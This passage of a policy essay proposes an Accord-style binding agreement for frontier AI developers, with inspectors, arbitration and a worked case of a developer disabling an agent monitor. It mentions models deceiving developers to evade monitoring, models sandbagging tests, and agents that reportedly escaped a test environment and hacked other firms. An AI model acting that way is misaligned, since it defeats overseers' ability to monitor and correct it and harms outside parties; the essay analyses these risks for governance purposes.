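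Each company is to set up four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team that makes sure the safeguards work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had adopted several of these practices before promising them.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work alongside a developer's staff, are the closest equivalent to union members in a distant plant. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give them "employee-like access" to verify safety commitments and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals. By the end of November, the company had begun working with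 such evaluators.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. He is right that penalties matter, but reporting can achieve something without them. The auditors at Pencils couldn't punish anyone, yet their visits helped reverse dismissals in Peru. However, the auditors had the support of a union and a public dispute, which an embedded evaluator lacks.

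Reports that stay inside the company are much less useful. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings went to the people they were about, as complaints do at the first step of most framework agreements.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) coordinates these evaluations. A release prompts the evaluation, so nobody has to complain first. But a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time the model could speed up the development of its successor.

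AI developers' commitments lack a joint body with members from outside the industry. Companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, but no outsider will be there to object if the standards are too low. The Alliance in Bangladesh did fairly well with the same industry-only model, but it had to keep up with the stricter Bangladesh Accord. The commitments made in Washington, Seoul and Paris also name no arbitrator, and no cloud host or large customer appears to have promised to drop a developer that breaks one.

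### A draft agreement

If developers, cloud hosts and outside organisations wanted to copy the Bangladesh Accord, a short version of their agreement might read as follows.

1. Duties. Each developer assesses the risks of a new model before training it and again before its own staff use it. It keeps the safeguards listed in an annex switched on, for contractors as well as customers. It reports a serious incident within 15 days.
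2. Inspectors. A chief inspector, who may not work for any signatory, assigns evaluators to each developer. The developer gives them the access an employee would have. Signatories pay for this in proportion to their revenue.
3. Publication. The inspector sends each finding to the developer within two weeks and publishes it within six. The developer may ask the inspector to withhold technical details, but not the finding itself.
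4. Committee. Developers and outside organisations hold three seats each, under a neutral chair. The committee rules on a complaint within 21 days. If it can't agree, the complainant may go to arbitration.
5. Arbitration. Three arbitrators sit in The Hague, under rules and a national law named in the agreement. They can order a developer to restore a safeguard, stop using a model, or pay up to 2 per cent of its annual revenue. In urgent cases a single arbitrator decides within 14 days.
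6. Expulsion. If a developer ignores an award for 30 days, the committee expels it, and the cloud hosts stop selling its models until it complies.

The two-week, six-week and 21-day limits come from the 2013 Accord. The clause on deadlock closes the gap the two clothing brands tried to use in The Hague. The 15-day limit for incidents comes from the legislative framework Anthropic published in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

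Defining a serious incident would take more care. One kind of incident in Anthropic's framework is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased Catastrophic Risk". A developer that did not want to report could argue for months about whether the increase was material. It would be safer to make developers report every such deception and let the inspector judge how much it matters.

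### A breach taken through it

Alder is an invented developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. On 2 March its engineers switch off the system that monitors what AI agents do inside the company, because it is slowing a training run. The annex lists that system as a safeguard. On 20 March an embedded evaluator notices a gap in the logs, and two engineers explain why.

The inspector sends the finding to Alder on 3 April. Alder replies that its own tests show the agents are harmless. The outside organisations complain to the committee that day, and on 24 April the committee splits three to three. On 27 April the organisations file for arbitration and ask for an urgent order. The inspector publishes the finding on 1 May, and on 11 May the single arbitrator orders Alder to switch the monitor back on.

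By then the monitor has been off for 70 days, and the training run may be over. The full tribunal would take much longer, since the first case in The Hague settled 17 months after the unions filed it. Factory repairs could wait that long, at some risk to the workers, but an AI developer may have replaced the model twice in that time. The draft would work better if the inspector's finding took effect at once and Alder had to ask the arbitrator to suspend it. Alder would then have had to restore the monitor on 3 April, after 32 days.

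Alder might still think the breach worthwhile. Suppose it gains $300 million by releasing its next model a month early. If it expects a 50 per cent chance that anyone notices and a 50 per cent chance that the tribunal then orders the maximum of $400 million, the expected cost is only $100 million. Embedded evaluators who raise the chance of discovery to 90 per cent bring the cost to $180 million, still less than the gain. Doubling the maximum to 4 per cent of revenue as well brings it to $360 million, and Alder leaves the monitor on. Doubling the maximum without the evaluators brings it to only $200 million, so the agreement needs both.

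Expulsion does not affect this calculation much, because Alder can avoid it by obeying the award. But the threat of expulsion makes Alder pay. Without it, the complainants would have to ask a court to enforce the award under the New York Convention, which could take another year.

### Where the comparison fails

An engineer can see a cracked column, order a repair and check it afterwards. A test on an AI model is harder to interpret. If the model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. For this reason, the duties in the draft mostly concern what the developer does. For example, the logs can be used to check whether Alder's monitor was on. As in the La Poste case, however, following the procedures does not guarantee a better result.

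Few people outside the developers know how to assess a frontier model, whereas the Accord in Bangladesh could draw on the world's fire and structural engineers. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the companies it inspects, and some of its staff would hope to go back to them. But it would have much less to inspect, perhaps ten companies, compared with the more than 1,800 factories the Accord's engineers had to visit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that because only a small number of firms build these systems, the law can follow what they do without a massive increase in the state's capacity.

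Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Accord's inspectors could publish everything they found wrong with a building, because a list of missing fire doors would not help a rival factory. But a report on how an agent got past its safeguards might help an attacker or a competitor, so an inspector might agree with some of Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of automated research.

Governments also add secrecy. In early August 2026 the White House met the leading developers and settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller developers' complaints about this. A month later a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test for cyberattack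 skills, but if the rules are private, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has broken them.

Competition law limits what developers can promise each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a joint pause could count as such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a company may pause on its own, because that involves no agreement, and that developers may all pause if a law requires it. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI did this together with a competitor, it might break the law, although the charter is vague about which project would qualify and when.

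This is why the draft contains no joint limit on the speed of development. Sharing inspectors and publishing findings restrict output much less directly than a pause does, although the developers would want a lawyer's opinion on the power to stop a model and on the hosts' promise to stop selling it. Omitting the limit has a serious drawback, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who race for a prize while sharing the risk of a disaster, and applies the model to the White House accord. If audits make safety research more productive, the developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each developer would still choose its own speed. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the effect is plausible because a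 company that feels safer has less reason to wait.

Finally, AI developers have no equivalent of the brands that bought from the factories. Under the Accord, the brands signed the promise and the factories had to carry it out, whereas an AI developer does both. The factory owners also faced many buyers who had all promised to leave factories that didn't comply. Alder faces only a few cloud hosts, which earn money from its models.

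### Who could stand in for the unions and the brands

Cloud hosts come closest to playing the role of the brands, because a developer they drop loses customers at once. But hosts can have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, sells other developers' models and competes with them, so a rival it dropped for a safety breach would say that Google wanted its customers. An inspector's published finding would make that accusation less convincing, as would leaving expulsions to a committee in which no host has a majority.

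A large customer's power over a developer helps enforce a safety promise only if the customer wants the promise kept. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. This was roughly what H&M threatened to do to Gokaldas, except that the Pentagon punished its supplier for keeping a limit. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

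Insurers lose money when a policyholder causes harm, so they have their own reason to check a developer's safety practices. They could charge more for a developer without outside audits, much as they charge more for a building without sprinklers. In 2025 AIUC, an insurance startup, published a standard for auditing AI systems, written with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. They also cap what they pay, so an insurer with a $500 million limit has no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $500 million one. Insurers are probably more useful for preventing everyday failures, such as an agent leaking customers' data, than for preventing catastrophes.

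Employees have more influence than any of these groups, and they can see what happens inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that became necessary. A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

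The letter seems to have had some effect on the debate. In September Amodei used its phrase for his own plan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. But the letter was easy to support because the signatories made their request to Washington and demanded nothing specific of their employers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on ways to pace development.

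Unlike the signatories, a union could have filed a complaint under an agreement, or called a strike if the company ignored it. Many AI workers also own shares in their employer, so they gain from the speed that worries them. Their strongest threat is to leave, and Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it works. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

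This is a company's account of its own good influence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests a reason to doubt it. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic may name the practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care about it. Either way, the method works only for practices that candidates can see before joining, which would exclude Alder's monitor.

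### Proposals for binding agreements

The proposal closest to the draft is the "mutual auditor" discussed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*. Each developer would sign its own contract with the same outside auditor, who would test all their frontier models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would have to pause certain research and development. The developers would not make promises to each other, which might reduce the problem with competition law, but a court could still treat a set of identical contracts as one agreement between rivals.

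The auditor would also need an incentive to enforce the contracts. An auditor who depends on the developers' fees could easily become as passive as UNI was at ISS. A passive auditor would matter less if outside organisations could also sue to enforce the contracts.

Amodei's September plan goes further on speed. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support, so developers could not carry out that part without a law or an official exemption.

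Other proposals would bind states, which would then have to control their own developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting dangerous research and the size of training runs. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust each other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such ideas and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty that relies partly on audits. Unlike an Accord-style agreement, a treaty could reach developers that would never sign a voluntary text. But governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty, and they may protect their own companies when a breach is discovered.

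No developers appear to have signed any of these kinds of binding agreement so far. The strictest labour agreements followed disasters or scandals with identifiable victims, such as the Rana Plaza collapse. Amodei notes that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The incident led to a letter, several essays and a one-page accord.

A worse incident might make developers willing to agree to much more within days. They would then sign whatever draft was available, perhaps with gaps like those in the 2013 Accord's arbitration clause. A group that drafted an AI agreement now could avoid such gaps.

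### Whether voluntary commitments delay law or prepare it

Amodei himself says that voluntary commitments are not enough. In his November essay he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others operate safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the legislation he outlined:

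- Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee.
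- A much more capable model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait might last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

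The proposals have drawn objections from several sides. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was writing rules to suit itself. In October he had criticized an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He warned that this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). That is a reasonable worry about a fixed number, since the computing power available to small companies keeps growing. Legislators could address it by revising the threshold regularly. Anthropic's June framework already proposed a review at least once a year, and a later move to thresholds based on what models can do.

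Critics who want regulation also distrust Anthropic as its sponsor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the November plan but finds Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

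*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it for a short delay. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has postponed its next run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem with a longer delay. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Competition law makes it hard for them to solve this by agreeing among themselves.

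The argument that voluntary commitments delay legislation depends on how politicians use them. Basu writes that the White House accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Officials who oppose regulation can now point to a signed text. But Trump had dismissed calls for regulation earlier that month, and neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to act, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported two weeks before the signing. The accord can't have caused that reluctance, but it may prolong it.

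The best evidence that commitments prepare the way for legislation comes from US states. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California and New York now require this, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Legislators could see what a framework looked like and that companies could produce one. Companies that already publish lose little from such a law, and they gain if it forces their competitors to do the same. Sodexo hoped for something similar when the IUF promised to seek agreements with its rivals. We can't tell whether the states would have acted anyway, but a promise seems easier to turn into law when it produces a public document.

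Companies can also try to make their commitments the most that the law can require of them. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the requirements of state laws such as California's into federal law and stop states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to do more in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. This liability would give insurers a reason to inspect developers.

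Congress may take this up soon. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported at the start of December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, and Democrats will control both houses from January. The experts Stanton interviewed disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. If Cohen is right, the United States may have no federal law on frontier AI before 2029, leaving state laws as the only binding American rules on it.
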